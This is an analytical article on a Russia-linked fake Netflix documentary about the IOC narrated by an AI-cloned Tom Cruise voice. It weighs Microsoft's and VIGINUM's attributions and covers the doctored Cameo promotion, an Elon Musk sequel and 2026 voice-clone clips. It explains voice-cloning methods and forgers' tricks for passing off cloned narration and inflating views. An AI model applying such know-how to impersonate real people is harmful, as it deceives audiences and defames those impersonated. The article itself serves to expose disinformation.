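# "Olympics Has Fallen": the fake Netflix documentary with an AI-cloned Tom Cruise voice

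## The film and its target

*Olympics Has Fallen* is a fake Netflix documentary about the International Olympic Committee (IOC) that appeared on the messaging app Telegram in June 2023. It is narrated by an AI-generated imitation of the voice of the actor Tom Cruise, who had nothing to do with the film. The film presents the IOC's leaders as corrupt, above all Thomas Bach, the IOC's president at the time. The title is a pun on *Olympus Has Fallen*, a 2013 thriller in which Cruise does not appear.

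In *Russian influence efforts converge on 2024 Paris Olympic Games* (2024), Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) attributed the film to a Russia-affiliated group it calls Storm-1679. MTAC tracks influence operations, which are covert, organised efforts to change what a foreign public believes or does, often with forged material and fake accounts. Attributing an operation to a particular group or state requires separate evidence, but the choice of target is hard to understand without the dispute between Russia and the IOC, which was intense in the spring of 2023.

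### Russia's quarrel with the IOC

Russia's quarrel with the IOC began with doping. A commission led by Samuel Schmid, a former president of Switzerland, spent 17 months examining evidence that Russia had manipulated its drug testing, including at the laboratory of the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi. The commission confirmed the manipulation, and in December 2017 the IOC suspended the Russian Olympic Committee. Microsoft says Russia was barred from the 2018 Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. This is correct but a little misleading, because Russian athletes who satisfied a testing panel that they were clean still competed, under the Olympic flag and the name "Olympic Athlete from Russia". The IOC also ordered the Russian committee to pay $15 million and banned Vitaly Mutko, the sports minister at the time of Sochi, from all future Games.

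The IOC took harsher measures after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days it recommended that sports federations bar athletes from Russia and its ally Belarus from international competition, and accept them as neutrals only where exclusion was impossible at short notice. It also withdrew the gold Olympic Order, an honour Vladimir Putin had held since 2001.

On 28 March 2023 the IOC opened the door part of the way. Federations could now readmit Russians and Belarusians as "Individual Neutral Athletes", on conditions:

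- no teams, and no flag, anthem or national colours;
- nobody who actively supported the war;
- nobody under contract to the military or the national security agencies.

The rule on contracts mattered in Russia because army and police clubs have trained many of the country's best athletes since Soviet times. The athletes' commission of the Russian Olympic Committee objected to discrimination by "affiliation to certain entities developing sports for decades". The March text covered only the federations' own competitions, and the IOC explicitly postponed a decision on Paris. The IOC dates the Paris eligibility conditions to 8 December 2023. Its announcement, which the International Canoe Federation republished, let neutral athletes who had qualified compete in Paris under conditions based on those of March.

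### What could have prompted a film in June 2023

Microsoft's account of the motive does not fit the dates. Its report describes the IOC's confirmation that Russians could compete in Paris only as neutrals, and places the first influence operations "shortly after this decision". The news article it cites for the decision is dated 9 December 2023, yet the same report says the Olympic campaign began in June 2023, with the film as its first product. Although the June date rests mostly on Microsoft's word, the film must predate the December decision. On 9 November 2023, the IOC (2023) published a statement about fake news that already mentioned a defamatory documentary from "earlier this year" with the AI-generated voice of a Hollywood actor.

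The March recommendations are a much better candidate for the "decision" in Microsoft's account. They came roughly three months before the film, and Russian officials objected to them immediately and loudly. Two days after their release, foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova attributed them to a Western wish to exclude Russia from world sport (TASS, *IOC's recommendations motivated by desire to exclude Russia from world sports*). Stanislav Pozdnyakov, the head of the Russian Olympic Committee, also denounced them, and the athletes' commission backed him, calling them "excessive and discriminatory" (Reuters, *Russian athletes say IOC participation plan 'excessive and discriminatory'*). Russian objections continued into June, the month of the film. In a speech on 22 June, Bach told IOC members that the Russian side found the conditions "unacceptable, humiliating and discriminatory" (IOC,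 2023). Microsoft's account doesn't hold up as written, with that footnote, but it does if "decision" means the neutral-athlete policy in general, going back to March.

A dispute over boxing may also have motivated the film, which has a passage on the sport. On the day of Bach's speech, the IOC (2023) withdrew recognition from the International Boxing Association, which RNZ's *IOC won't recognise Russian backed International Boxing Association* (2023) calls "Russian backed" in its headline. That decision probably came too late to prompt the film, because the IOC's executive board backed the expulsion only on 7 June and Microsoft judged that the film's makers had put considerable time into it. The older dispute could still have played a part, since the IOC had suspended the association's recognition in 2019.

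All of this is inferred from dates and assumes that the film's maker was Russian. Ukraine's government was also angry with Bach that June, so the attack on him does not identify who made the film. In the same speech, he complained that Ukraine, which wanted "total isolation" of Russian and Belarusian athletes, was denouncing the IOC for siding with Russia.

Russia has a record of acting against the Games, and Microsoft presents the film as the latest example. The Soviet Union boycotted the 1984 Summer Games in Los Angeles. US officials also linked Soviet actors to leaflets sent to Olympic committees in countries including Zimbabwe, Sri Lanka and South Korea, claiming that American extremists would attack non-white competitors. In 2016 Russian hackers broke into the World Anti-Doping Agency and released medical information about the tennis players Serena and Venus Williams and the gymnast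 Simone Biles. Two years later the "Olympic Destroyer" cyberattack knocked some of the Pyeongchang Games' internal servers offline. The hackers had posed as North Koreans, RFE/RL reports, and in 2020 the US Justice Department charged two officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the attack. The two hacks are the most recent of these precedents, and both came while Russia and the Olympic authorities were fighting over doping. None of the earlier actions used a long film with a celebrity narrator.

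### What is in the film

Gizmodo's *Fake Tom Cruise Movie About the Paris Olympics Tied to Russian Disinformation* gives the fullest description by someone who watched the film. Each episode opens with the animated red N and "ta-dum" sound that begin real Netflix programmes. Dramatic music plays under the narration, and Microsoft noted slick computer-generated effects and more skill than it saw in most influence campaigns. The promotional material included a poster with Cruise's face, fake five-star reviews, and posts on the Telegram channel signed "Tom and the Netflix team". One post, quoted in The New Daily's *AI Tom Cruise used for Russian attack on Paris Olympics*, calls Bach a "cartoonish Hollywood villain".

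The script is much weaker than the packaging. The false Cruise promises to expose the "venal executives" of the IOC, who are "slowly and painfully destroying the Olympic sports". He attacks Bach most harshly. In lines quoted by TVP World, he says that Bach "isn't even a fake god" and likens him to Autolycus, a thief in Greek myth and a son of the god Hermes. The narrator also accuses IOC members of enjoying special privileges, such as VIP services during the Games. He then turns to his own privileges, saying that the craziest thing he ever demanded on a film was a two-bedroom hotel suite for himself and his Scientology spiritual guide.

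That swerve is typical. The writers seem to have worried that the audience would wonder why Tom Cruise was lecturing them on sports administration, and they kept giving reasons. The main one is *Jerry Maguire*, the 1996 film in which Cruise played a sports agent with a conscience. The narrator recalls that his character wrote a 25-page mission statement about dishonesty in sports management, and adds that Jerry's wish for justice for athletes "makes him extremely relatable". Gizmodo thought this sounded like the makers' own strategy notes read aloud, which seems right, since the passage does more to explain the casting than to support the case against the IOC.

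Some of the film's case is true. It discusses Wu Ching-kuo, a Taiwanese official who had run AIBA, as the International Boxing Association was then called, since 2006. AIBA's disciplinary commission suspended him in October 2017. According to RTÉ's *AIBA suspend president as bankruptcy fears grow*, the commission accused him of misleading national federations about AIBA's finances, and said the organisation was £11.6 million in debt and on the "verge of bankruptcy". The auditors KPMG would not sign off its 2016 accounts. Wu fought the suspension in a Swiss court. Free Malaysia Today's *AIBA bans ex-boss for life with boxing's Olympic future in peril* (2018) reports that AIBA banned him for life a year after suspending him, after investigators at K2 Intelligence documented gross negligence and financial mismanagement.

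Wu sat on the IOC's executive board when AIBA suspended him, which made him a natural subject for a film about misconduct near the top of the Olympic movement. His case was less useful against Bach, who had beaten him in the 2013 election for IOC president. Gizmodo found news reports that supported other claims in the film about Olympic officials. Viewers who looked up Wu's story and found it in the ordinary press would have been more likely to believe the rest of the narration.

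### How long it is

Microsoft calls the film "feature-length", and The Moscow Times' *Olympic Chiefs Say Russian Disinformation Inevitable Ahead of Paris Games* (2024) uses the same label seven weeks later. Gizmodo counted four episodes of nine minutes each. The total, about 36 minutes, is below the 40-minute threshold for a feature set by the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars.

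Gizmodo's count is the one to use because it comes from a viewer and gives actual numbers, while Microsoft's report has no running time. The film's narrator also calls it "this series", and the Telegram channel advertised a documentary series on Netflix, according to Myth Detector's *False information about the Paris Olympics*. Mathur and Karnik, two researchers at the security company McAfee, call the original a "short series" in *Olympics Has Fallen*, their article about a 2024 sequel. Microsoft may have meant only that the film was far longer than the brief clips such groups usually post, which is true. Clint Watts, who led MTAC, told RFE/RL that his team had not previously seen anyone try to use generative AI "across an entire piece of content".

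### The cloned voice

Voice cloning normally starts with a speech model trained on a large set of transcribed recordings from many speakers. The model learns how written words correspond to sounds and how speakers differ in pitch, timbre, accent and pace. The user then supplies recordings of the target. In one method, the model trains further on those recordings until its output resembles them. In a quicker method, a second network converts the recordings into a list of numbers that describes the voice and guides the model as it generates speech. The user then types a script, and the model produces the audio. By 2023 the quicker method could produce a recognisable copy from a minute or less of clean speech, and Mathur and Karnik note that such tools had made convincing fake audio cheap. Anyone cloning Cruise's voice can draw on four decades of his films and interviews.

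In another technique, voice conversion, a person performs the lines and the model changes only the sound of the voice, keeping the performer's timing and emphasis. Microsoft, Gizmodo and McAfee's researchers do not name the tool or technique behind the fake Cruise voice. Gizmodo found the voice realistic but at times stilted. A competent performer would probably have avoided the stiffness, which suggests that the model read a typed script, but this is a guess based on one reporter's description.

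Gizmodo's reporter also noticed that the narrator repeats a line for no reason and that the sound briefly cuts out at another point. Gizmodo took these for editing errors. The repetition, which nobody fixed before release, could equally have come from the speech model, since models of that period sometimes repeated or skipped words.

Gizmodo thought the most telling flaw was the narrator's use of "hockey match" in the first episode, where an American would say "game". Russian uses *match* for hockey, so the phrase fits a Russian writer, but it fits a British one just as well. It shows only that this is not how Tom Cruise would naturally talk. Gizmodo does not mention a similar oddity in the line about Bach, which describes him as a copycat of "Autolycus from Hermes". A native English speaker would not use "from" to say that Autolycus was the son of Hermes.

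Most of these giveaways are in the writing and editing, and only the stiffness is in the voice itself. Gizmodo also listened after Microsoft had declared the film a fake, and knowing that makes faults easier to hear. Viewers in the summer of 2023 had no such warning, though a search of Netflix's catalogue would have shown them that the film wasn't a Netflix documentary.

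## Who made the film

Nothing in the film reliably identifies its maker, so any attribution depends on who spread it and what else they produced. Microsoft's report of 2 June 2024, the most detailed attempt to identify the maker, makes a good case that the film came from a pro-Russian operation, but a much weaker public case that it came from Storm-1679 in particular.

### Microsoft's case

Microsoft describes Storm-1679 as a prolific Russian influence actor that had heavily targeted Ukrainian refugees in the US and Europe before it turned to the Olympics in June 2023. It usually makes short videos that pose as clips from well-known news outlets. Microsoft infers that the Olympic material was meant to discredit the IOC and to make people expect violence in Paris during the Games. Most of the later forgeries that Microsoft lists are about terrorism rather than the IOC, so their link to the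 film must rest on something other than subject matter.

Microsoft bases the connection on how the film spread. Telegram channels that normally carried pro-Kremlin material suddenly began promoting it, and accounts that Microsoft associates with Storm-1679 pushed it on several platforms. Adverts for the film also appeared in videos that had been bought from American celebrities on the website Cameo and then doctored to smear Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as a drug addict.

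The Cameo videos are the strongest evidence in the report. Their editor wanted to smear Zelensky and find an audience for the film, which all but rules out the Ukrainian government, despite its own quarrel with Bach. A prankster or a rival within sport is also unlikely, since neither had much reason to attack Zelensky. But Microsoft saw the first Cameo video in late July 2023, weeks after the film's release, so the editor could have been promoting somebody else's work.

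In the blog post that accompanied its report, Microsoft (2024) called the film's polish a "significant increase in skill and effort". The polish suggests a team with a budget, but doesn't show who funded it. The attribution to Storm-1679 is also slightly awkward, because such a polished series is quite unlike the short news clips that Microsoft calls the group's principal tactic.

At the end of the report, Microsoft predicted that Russian operators would publish in more languages, use more generative AI, and rely more on bots, which can fake popular support and are easy to disown. It also warned that they might stage protests or provocations near Olympic venues to undermine confidence in the IOC and the French security forces. These forecasts cover Russian operators in general, so their accuracy is not evidence of who made the film.

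### What a "Storm" number means

Microsoft names the groups it tracks after weather. When Microsoft (2023) introduced the system that April, it reserved "Blizzard" for Russian state hackers and "Flood" for influence operations. "Storm" with a four-digit number is a temporary label for a cluster of activity that analysts are still investigating. The cluster keeps its number until Microsoft has high confidence about the origin or identity of whoever is behind it. Before giving a full name, Microsoft wants to know the group's infrastructure, tools, targets and motives. It may never learn enough about some clusters, so a Storm name can last indefinitely.

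In September 2025 Microsoft's public list still identified Storm-1679 only by number, with the label "Russia, Influence operations". By then Microsoft had renamed Storm-1099 Ruza Flood. That group is behind Doppelganger, a Russian operation that clones the websites of real news outlets. Microsoft was evidently sure enough of Storm-1679's Russian origin to publish it, so it probably lacked a clear picture of the people involved. "Storm-1679" is therefore a name for activity that Microsoft believes belongs together, rather than for a known organisation. Microsoft's phrase "Russia-affiliated" also leaves open whether the Russian state runs the group, pays it or merely benefits from it.

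### Which evidence is public

Microsoft published little of the evidence behind the attribution. The report's footnotes link to Telegram posts for several later forgeries, in channels called sheyhtamir1974 and belshkvarka, and to an X post for a fake CIA video, but not to the film's Telegram channel, its website or the posts that promoted it. Microsoft doesn't name the accounts it associates with Storm-1679, explain how it made the association, or state how confident it is. It may well have more evidence. In its 2023 explanation of the naming system, Microsoft wrote that it defines groups partly from its own telemetry, the data its products and services send back, which outsiders can't check.

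It is also unclear when Microsoft linked the Cameo videos to Storm-1679. The June 2024 report cites the company's December 2023 report as having already described how Storm-1679 deceived the celebrities, but the earlier report never mentions that name. *Russian threat actors dig in, prepare to seize on war fatigue* (2023) attributes the videos to an "unknown Russia-aligned influence actor". It also describes a series of fake news clips, which Microsoft traced back to April 2022, as a separate campaign by an unknown actor. By June 2024, Microsoft was attributing both the Cameo videos and fake news clips of the same type to Storm-1679. Analysts often link activity after the fact, and doing so is not suspicious. But Microsoft never published what connected these campaigns, and the Cameo videos are the main public link between the film and the group.

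In *Russian influence and cyber operations adapt for long haul* (2023), the blog post for its December report, Microsoft wrote that Russian propagandists had not yet shown "sophisticated capabilities" in using AI for influence operations. This makes the timing look stranger, because the film was then about six months old and the IOC had publicly described its AI-generated voice a month earlier. Perhaps Microsoft didn't count a cloned voice as sophisticated, but it seems more likely that its analysts had not yet tied the film to Russia. Watts later told RFE/RL that the film was the first of its kind his team had seen, and it would have been odd to leave it out of a report on Russian influence operations.

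### Russia's denial and the IOC's statement

RFE/RL reported in July 2024 that Russia and its embassy in France denied any such campaign. The denial is weak evidence, because Russia would have reason to issue it whether or not it was true. In *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026), Sophie Williams-Dunning, a researcher at the British think tank RUSI, says that anonymous campaigns give Russia a "plausible deniability" that it doesn't have with state outlets such as RT.

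The IOC's statement of 9 November 2023 is more useful because it linked the film to other forgeries almost seven months before Microsoft's report. The IOC mentioned the film alongside a new wave of fake news posts, one of which contained invented quotations from its representatives, and said that all this "appears to be part of an organised disinformation campaign". It gave no evidence and named no country. It may have been cautious because it was a month away from announcing whether Russians could compete in Paris.

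### Is Storm-1679 the same as Matryoshka?

French officials and independent researchers track a pro-Russian campaign that they call Matryoshka, after the nesting dolls. Its operators send forged news items to journalists and fact-checkers and ask them to investigate. The research groups Check First and Reset call it Operation Overload. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer and Smirnova, 2026), written for the German research centre CeMAS, treats Matryoshka, Operation Overload and Storm-1679 as three names for one campaign.

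VIGINUM's *MATRIOCHKA* (2024), a technical report by the French government service that detects foreign digital interference, came out in the same month as Microsoft's report. Both organisations discuss the forged CIA video, which warned people to stay away from the Games, and both cite the Telegram channels sheyhtamir1974 and belshkvarka (which VIGINUM spells slightly differently). VIGINUM's account of the video isn't independent confirmation, because it cites Microsoft's blog post as its source. VIGINUM investigated the Telegram channels itself and found that nearly all the forgeries in the campaign had appeared on such channels before they reached X.

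The shared channels are weaker evidence of a common producer than they look, because a channel that sells posts could easily carry forgeries from two different producers. VIGINUM thought the channels had different administrators, yet they often posted forgeries with the same wording, under headings such as "from a subscriber". It hypothesized that outsiders made the material and had the channels publish it in a coordinated way, possibly for money. The Russian investigative outlet Proekt had found that paid political posts were common on pro-Kremlin channels. Another channel in the network, thehandofkremlin, referred advertisers to a middleman who openly sold posts.

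The dates cast doubt on the claim that Matryoshka made the film. VIGINUM dates the first known Matryoshka operation to 5 September 2023, when accounts on X circulated a fake Fox News report, and notes that Check First dates the start of the campaign to August. The film appeared in June, before either date. VIGINUM's report doesn't mention the film.

However, VIGINUM and Microsoft use their labels for slightly different things. VIGINUM defines Matryoshka by how it distributes forgeries, and suspects that its operators reuse material first made for Russian audiences. Microsoft uses "Storm-1679" for the producer of the forgeries. One team could have made the film in the spring of 2023 and later supplied the clips that Matryoshka's operators began pushing that September. If Storm-1679 also made the fake news clips that Microsoft traced to April 2022, it was working long before Matryoshka's known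 start. The two names probably cover much of the same activity, but the film falls outside Matryoshka as VIGINUM defines it. The film also wasn't first made for Russians, since its narration was in English and its promotion was aimed at Americans and Europeans.

More recent forgeries resemble the film a little more. Pablo Maristany of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian propagandists generate AI videos to discredit Ukrainian Olympians* (2026) that AI voiceovers impersonating people set Matryoshka apart. One video from that February used a cloned voice of Kirsty Coventry, Bach's successor as IOC president, to insult Ukrainian athletes. But voice cloning was so widely available by 2026 that the resemblance is weak evidence of who made a film in 2023.

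Researchers had not identified Matryoshka's operators by then either. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, had followed the campaign for several years and examined 43 of its recent fakes. It concluded, according to Bulin in *BBC: Russians are running a massive fake campaign at the Olympics*, that almost nothing is known about where Matryoshka operates, who runs it or whether it has ties to the Kremlin. Even if Storm-1679 and Matryoshka are the same group, that doesn't identify the people who made the film.

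### A possible link to Doppelganger

VIGINUM hypothesized that the people behind Doppelganger, which it calls RRN, made the forgeries. Doppelganger had published very similar fake reports, including a March 2023 video in the style of the newspaper *Le Figaro* that blamed the US and Britain for blowing up the Nord Stream gas pipelines. VIGINUM's other evidence came from leaked documents published by the *Washington Post*. These show sheyhtamir1974 on the dashboards of a "Centre S", which may have ties to Russia's Presidential Administration, the office that serves Putin. The administration is also suspected of hiring the Social Design Agency and Struktura, the two companies publicly accused of running Doppelganger. VIGINUM admitted that it had no technical evidence linking Matryoshka to whoever made the forgeries.

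Clemson University and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency have since suggested a link to the same two companies. According to Meyer, the evidence is that tactics and distribution networks overlap and that the same channel appears in the Centre S leak. VIGINUM had already relied on that leak, so the agreement among these researchers is weaker evidence than it seems. Microsoft lists the two groups separately. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by the security company Alethea, also counts Doppelganger and Matryoshka as separate operations, though one contractor could run both.

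In its December 2023 report, Microsoft credited Doppelganger's operators with *Ukraine Inc.*, an anti-Ukrainian cartoon series. A series is closer in format to a four-part fake documentary than a short news clip is, so this detail fits Doppelganger better than Storm-1679. Like much of the other evidence, though, it is only a resemblance.

The most detailed information on Doppelganger's staff comes from The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet that obtained hacked correspondence between the Presidential Administration and the Social Design Agency. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a folder that the agency compiled for the administration about the group's work. The folder included reports on a fake video in which Turkish nationalists threatened visitors to the Paris Games. Microsoft had discussed that video in 2024 but lacked the information to attribute it. Lyndell also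 quotes an assignment from early June 2024 that asked an operative for Olympic material "for discrediting and planting".

Neither item is the film, since the video dates from November 2023 and the assignment came a year after the film's release. *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026), dekoder's German summary of the investigation, lists six main findings and mentions neither the film nor Matryoshka. The correspondence strengthens the case that people working for the Kremlin produced anti-Olympic forgeries, but it bears on the film only indirectly. It shows that a team with official backing had existed since 2022 and that its instructions for making fakes included deepfakes.

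The folder also calls for caution, because a contractor reporting to its client has a reason to claim credit. It lists as a success a false story about a yacht belonging to Zelensky, which also ran on DC Weekly, a fake news site founded by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, which Hock (2026) wrote with Max Bernhard for the German outlet CORRECTIV, describes Dougan as the presumed architect of a different operation. Either the two operations worked together or the agency took credit for somebody else's story. Even if the film appeared in such a folder, that alone wouldn't prove that the agency had made it.

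### What would settle the question

The evidence in the Dougan case is better. Hackers published data from his devices, including messages to an associate, in which CORRECTIV found confirmation that a Russian think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, had financed his work. Comparable evidence for the film would be script drafts, editing files or a bill for the cloned voice, dated before the release and traceable to a particular person. An order for the film or an invoice to a client would show who commissioned it.

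Companies may also have records of who paid Cameo for the celebrity messages, registered the film's website and opened its Telegram channel. The Cameo payments alone would identify only a promoter, but if the buyer also owned the website, that would be strong evidence of a link to the filmmakers. Microsoft could make its attribution easier to check, without a hack or court order, by publishing the accounts it associates with Storm-1679 and explaining why it connects them to the film.

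## How the film spread and what the cloned voice achieved

### Getting people to the Telegram channel

The film's promoters wanted to bring people to a Telegram channel that carried the film and shared its name. Microsoft reports that pro-Kremlin channels promoting the film urged their followers to scan a QR code, which opened the Telegram channel. A QR code still works in a screenshot or a video frame, so the promoters could put it in any image and people could share it across platforms. But reaching and watching the film took effort. People who saw the code on a phone couldn't simply point that phone's camera at it, and those who reached the channel still had to watch 36 minutes about sports administration.

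The channel tried to win over visitors with fake five-star reviews attributed to the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC. The New Daily also found fake social media posts in which Miley Cyrus, Mike Tyson and David Beckham praised the film. The one attributed to Beckham read, "Tom, saw your show with @netflix with my family!", according to TVP World. Another post accused Thomas Bach of destroying "mirrors", or copies, of the film's website in Britain, France, Germany and other countries, and claimed there were "thousands" more on Telegram. That number comes only from the promoters. The complaint suggests that somebody was getting copies of the site taken down, and it let the promoters present the film as something the IOC wanted to hide.

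The promotion continued into the autumn. On 6 October 2023 Olesya Loseva, a Russian television presenter, posted screenshots of articles that seemed to come from three French outlets: France Bleu, *Sud Ouest* and *L'Essor Isère*. France was in the middle of a bedbug scare, and the articles quoted Bach as joking that "rapid itching will become an Olympic sport". Myth Detector, a Georgian fact-checking site, concluded that the screenshots were forgeries and that Bach had never made the joke. Two of the screenshots included the film's poster, and the one in *Sud Ouest*'s name also had the QR code. Russian-language websites and accounts on Facebook and Telegram repeated the story. The joke was a clever place for an advert because it was much easier to share than a long film. It probably won the film few viewers, though, because the people sharing it mostly wrote in Russian and the film was in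 English.

These forgeries may explain why sources give different dates for the film. Microsoft says it appeared in June 2023, while Stone and Zuidijk (2024), in the Bloomberg article *Russian disinformation group—known by Microsoft as Storm-1679—uses fake Tom Cruise*, say it spread in the autumn. Both could be right if the promoters released it in June and kept advertising it until October. But Stone and Zuidijk were reporting Microsoft's findings and don't explain the later date, so it may just be a mistake.

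### The Cameo videos

The promoters also used real celebrities in the doctored Cameo videos. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft* (2023) reports that Russian propagandists bought at least seven personal messages from celebrities on the site. The celebrities were the actors Priscilla Presley, Elijah Wood, Dean Norris, Kate Flannery and John McGinley, the musician Shavo Odadjian, and Mike Tyson. All the messages followed a similar script, with the celebrity pleading with someone called "Vladimir" to get help for substance abuse. The celebrities would have had little reason to find the request suspicious, since encouraging strangers through hard times is normal on Cameo.

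Vladimir is the Russian form of President Zelensky's first name, Volodymyr, and an editor made the messages look as if they were meant for him. According to ASIS International's *Pro-Russian Disinformation Campaign Tries to Erode Sympathy for Ukraine With Celebrities*, the editor added emojis, links and sometimes the logo of a media outlet such as the gossip site TMZ. Pro-Russian communities and Russian state-affiliated media then circulated the edited messages. The adverts for the film carried QR codes for its channel, so the celebrities seemed to recommend it as well.

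This method of advertising the film needed no AI. The faces and voices were genuine, so a viewer looking for signs of a deepfake would have found none. That arguably made it more convincing than the film itself, which used a cloned Tom Cruise voice.

The videos began to surface in late July 2023, according to Microsoft, so they were probably a second push for a film that was already out. SiliconANGLE says they began to surface in June, which would make them part of the film's launch, but Microsoft's own date is more reliable.

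### Skilful, but apparently a flop

Clint Watts told RFE/RL that the film's use of generative AI was a first, but he said in the same interview that the film "never took off" with viewers. Most of the alarm in June 2024 was about how the makers produced the film, not how many people watched it, and Microsoft's report gave no audience figure.

Watts blamed the Netflix branding for the failure. The logo made the film look authentic, but it also infringed Netflix's trademark, which made the film easy to remove from YouTube and other platforms. But the IOC said in November 2023 that platforms had removed the film because it was fabricated and defamatory. NBC Miami's *Russia is trying to scare people away from the Paris Olympics* reports that YouTube took the film down at the IOC's request. That fits the IOC's explanation better, because a trademark complaint normally has to come from the trademark's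 owner. Netflix could have complained separately.

The takedowns can't fully explain the flop. The film was still on Telegram in June 2024, where Gizmodo watched all of it, so the promoters had a working copy for a year on the platform they had chosen to host it. On YouTube they lost the casual viewers who find videos through search or recommendations, but a film that people wanted to see could still have spread on Telegram.

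The size of the audience is unclear, because Watts gave no number and "never took off" could describe 500 viewers or 50,000. The closest available figure comes from CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, which says that after YouTube removed the film, it remained on a Telegram channel with over 400,000 subscribers, most of them engaging with Russian-language content. CryptoRank names no source for this, and most subscribers to a channel that size won't watch any particular video. The judgment that the film failed therefore rests on Watts's word, which deserves some weight because a team that tracks foreign threats has little to gain by calling one feeble. Stone and Zuidijk also note that posts like these typically attract little attention.

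The film got the attention of officials and journalists. In July 2024, eight months after the IOC's statement, its spokesman Mark Adams was still answering questions about the film. According to The Moscow Times, he said disinformation was getting "more and more sophisticated" and was something "we have to live with". Gizmodo noted renewed interest in the film as the Games approached and posted a minute of it. In almost all of this coverage the film was described as fake, so the coverage can't have done much to persuade people that Bach was corrupt, and would have been more useful to a contractor who needed to show a client that the film had drawn attention.

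### The Elon Musk sequel

On 24 June 2024, three weeks after Microsoft's report, a sequel titled *Olympics Has Fallen II: The End of Thomas Bach* appeared on Telegram. Its makers passed it off as a three-part Amazon Prime series narrated by Elon Musk. Mathur and Karnik, the McAfee researchers, thought the same creator had probably made both films. This time the makers faked the narrator's face as well as his voice. They took a real *Wall Street Journal* interview with Musk, changed the background, and used lip-sync software to match his mouth to the cloned speech. The altered interview appeared in a small window over the main picture. Mathur and Karnik spotted glitches in it but thought the voice was almost impossible to recognize as fake by ear.

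The sequel is hard to reconcile with Watts's explanation that the first film failed because of its Netflix logo. If the makers had believed that, they would probably not have put Amazon's logo on the next one. Perhaps they had stopped caring about YouTube, since Mathur and Karnik found the sequel on Telegram and on little-known public cloud storage. Or perhaps whoever paid for it cared more about a professional-looking product than about audience size.

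Mathur and Karnik report that the series attracted over 150,000 viewers within a week, but they don't explain how they counted. The most likely source is the view counter on Telegram posts, which goes up when a post appears on someone's screen, even if the person doesn't play the video. If they added the counts for three episodes, they may also have counted the same people three times.

Views are also easy to fake. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, tested the trade in fake engagement on seven platforms and found that manipulation is still cheap and easy to buy. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement. The platforms removed only about half of the accounts that the researchers identified, the best rate since the experiment began. The 150,000 figure is therefore good evidence that posts about the sequel reached many screens or that somebody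 paid to make it look that way, but not that anyone changed their mind about the IOC.

McAfee also uses the article to promote its Deepfake Detector, and a popular fake with an undetectable voice makes such a product look necessary. It repeatedly calls the series a scam, although it describes no attempt to take anybody's money. The number may still be right, but it would be more convincing if McAfee explained how it was obtained. Without a count for the Cruise film, nobody can tell whether the sequel did better.

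### Shorter clips in 2026

By the Winter Games in Milan and Cortina in February 2026, forgers were putting cloned voices into short clips. The most successful one imitated the Canadian broadcaster CBC. *Ukraine says Russia behind fake posts targeting Winter Olympics team*, by Malpas and Starkbauer, reports that the clip opened with 15 seconds of genuine video of Adrienne Arsenault, CBC's chief correspondent, before an AI copy of her voice took over. The voice claimed that organisers had housed Ukraine's athletes "as far away as possible" from the other teams because the Ukrainians had been "extremely toxic" in Paris. The real video didn't mention Ukraine, and the IOC said that the Ukrainians were in the same facilities as everyone else.

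The fake video of Kirsty Coventry, the IOC's president, had the same structure. It began with a real press conference and switched to a clone of her voice after a few seconds. According to Ukrainska Pravda, Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told the BBC that the forgers cut to stock footage when the false narration starts. They then don't have to match the cloned voice to the speaker's lips, and viewers have already seen the real person talking.

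Provereno Media, a fact-checking group in Estonia, traced the CBC fake to a post of 5 February on a Russian-language Telegram channel called "Odessa for Victory". Bots then amplified it, and pro-Kremlin media repeated the story as CBC's own reporting. The posts collected over a million views. EBU Spotlight's *False narratives and AI-generated images go viral amid 2026 Winter Olympics* (2026) singles out one post with about 62,000 views, so the million seems to be a total across many posts. Some of those views may have come from bots.

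The clip was an exception in a fairly small campaign. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fake Euronews videos used in large Milan Cortina Olympics disinformation campaign* cites figures from Antibot4Navalny, a group of researchers who track pro-Russian bots. The group attributed the campaign to Matryoshka and recorded roughly 60 posts about the Winter Games, compared with 190 about the Paris Games. It found at least 35 videos that impersonated media brands and other organisations. One of them, a fake Euronews report claiming that Ukrainian refugees had robbed a Euronews crew, got 114,000 views on X.

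That September, Matryoshka turned to the US midterm elections. Antibot4Navalny gave details of 16 videos to the Russian outlet The Insider, which published *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). The videos carried CNN's logo and seemed to show celebrities, including Julia Roberts and Christopher Lloyd, telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. At least eight posts, with two videos each, appeared on X on 11 and 12 September.

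Accounts differ on whether these videos used cloned voices. Bloomberg, as quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), calls them "AI-fabricated". Lautman's *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (2026) says that Matryoshka used real footage and manipulated the audio. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* describes authentic footage of celebrities with text laid over it. It is the best source because Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, investigated the posts itself. Some videos may have had altered sound and others only captions. Those with only captions would be closer to the Cameo videos of 2023 than to the Cruise film.

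The midterm videos also show that a high view count may not reflect a real audience. Views from a real audience tail off gradually, and some viewers react. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found some of the posts gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then stopped gaining views, with almost no likes or reposts.

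### Voice, format or platform?

If the view counts are accurate, the CBC fake had at least six times as many views as the Musk sequel, and presumably far more than the Cruise film. Voice quality probably doesn't explain the difference, since all three had a convincing clone, and Cruise and Musk are much more famous than Arsenault.

The choice of speaker may have mattered more. Viewers expect a CBC correspondent to report from the Olympics, while the makers of the Cruise film had to keep explaining why Tom Cruise was talking about the IOC. People are probably more willing to believe and share a clip of a familiar reporter in a familiar role. But bots can inflate a video's view count no matter who is speaking, as the midterm videos showed.

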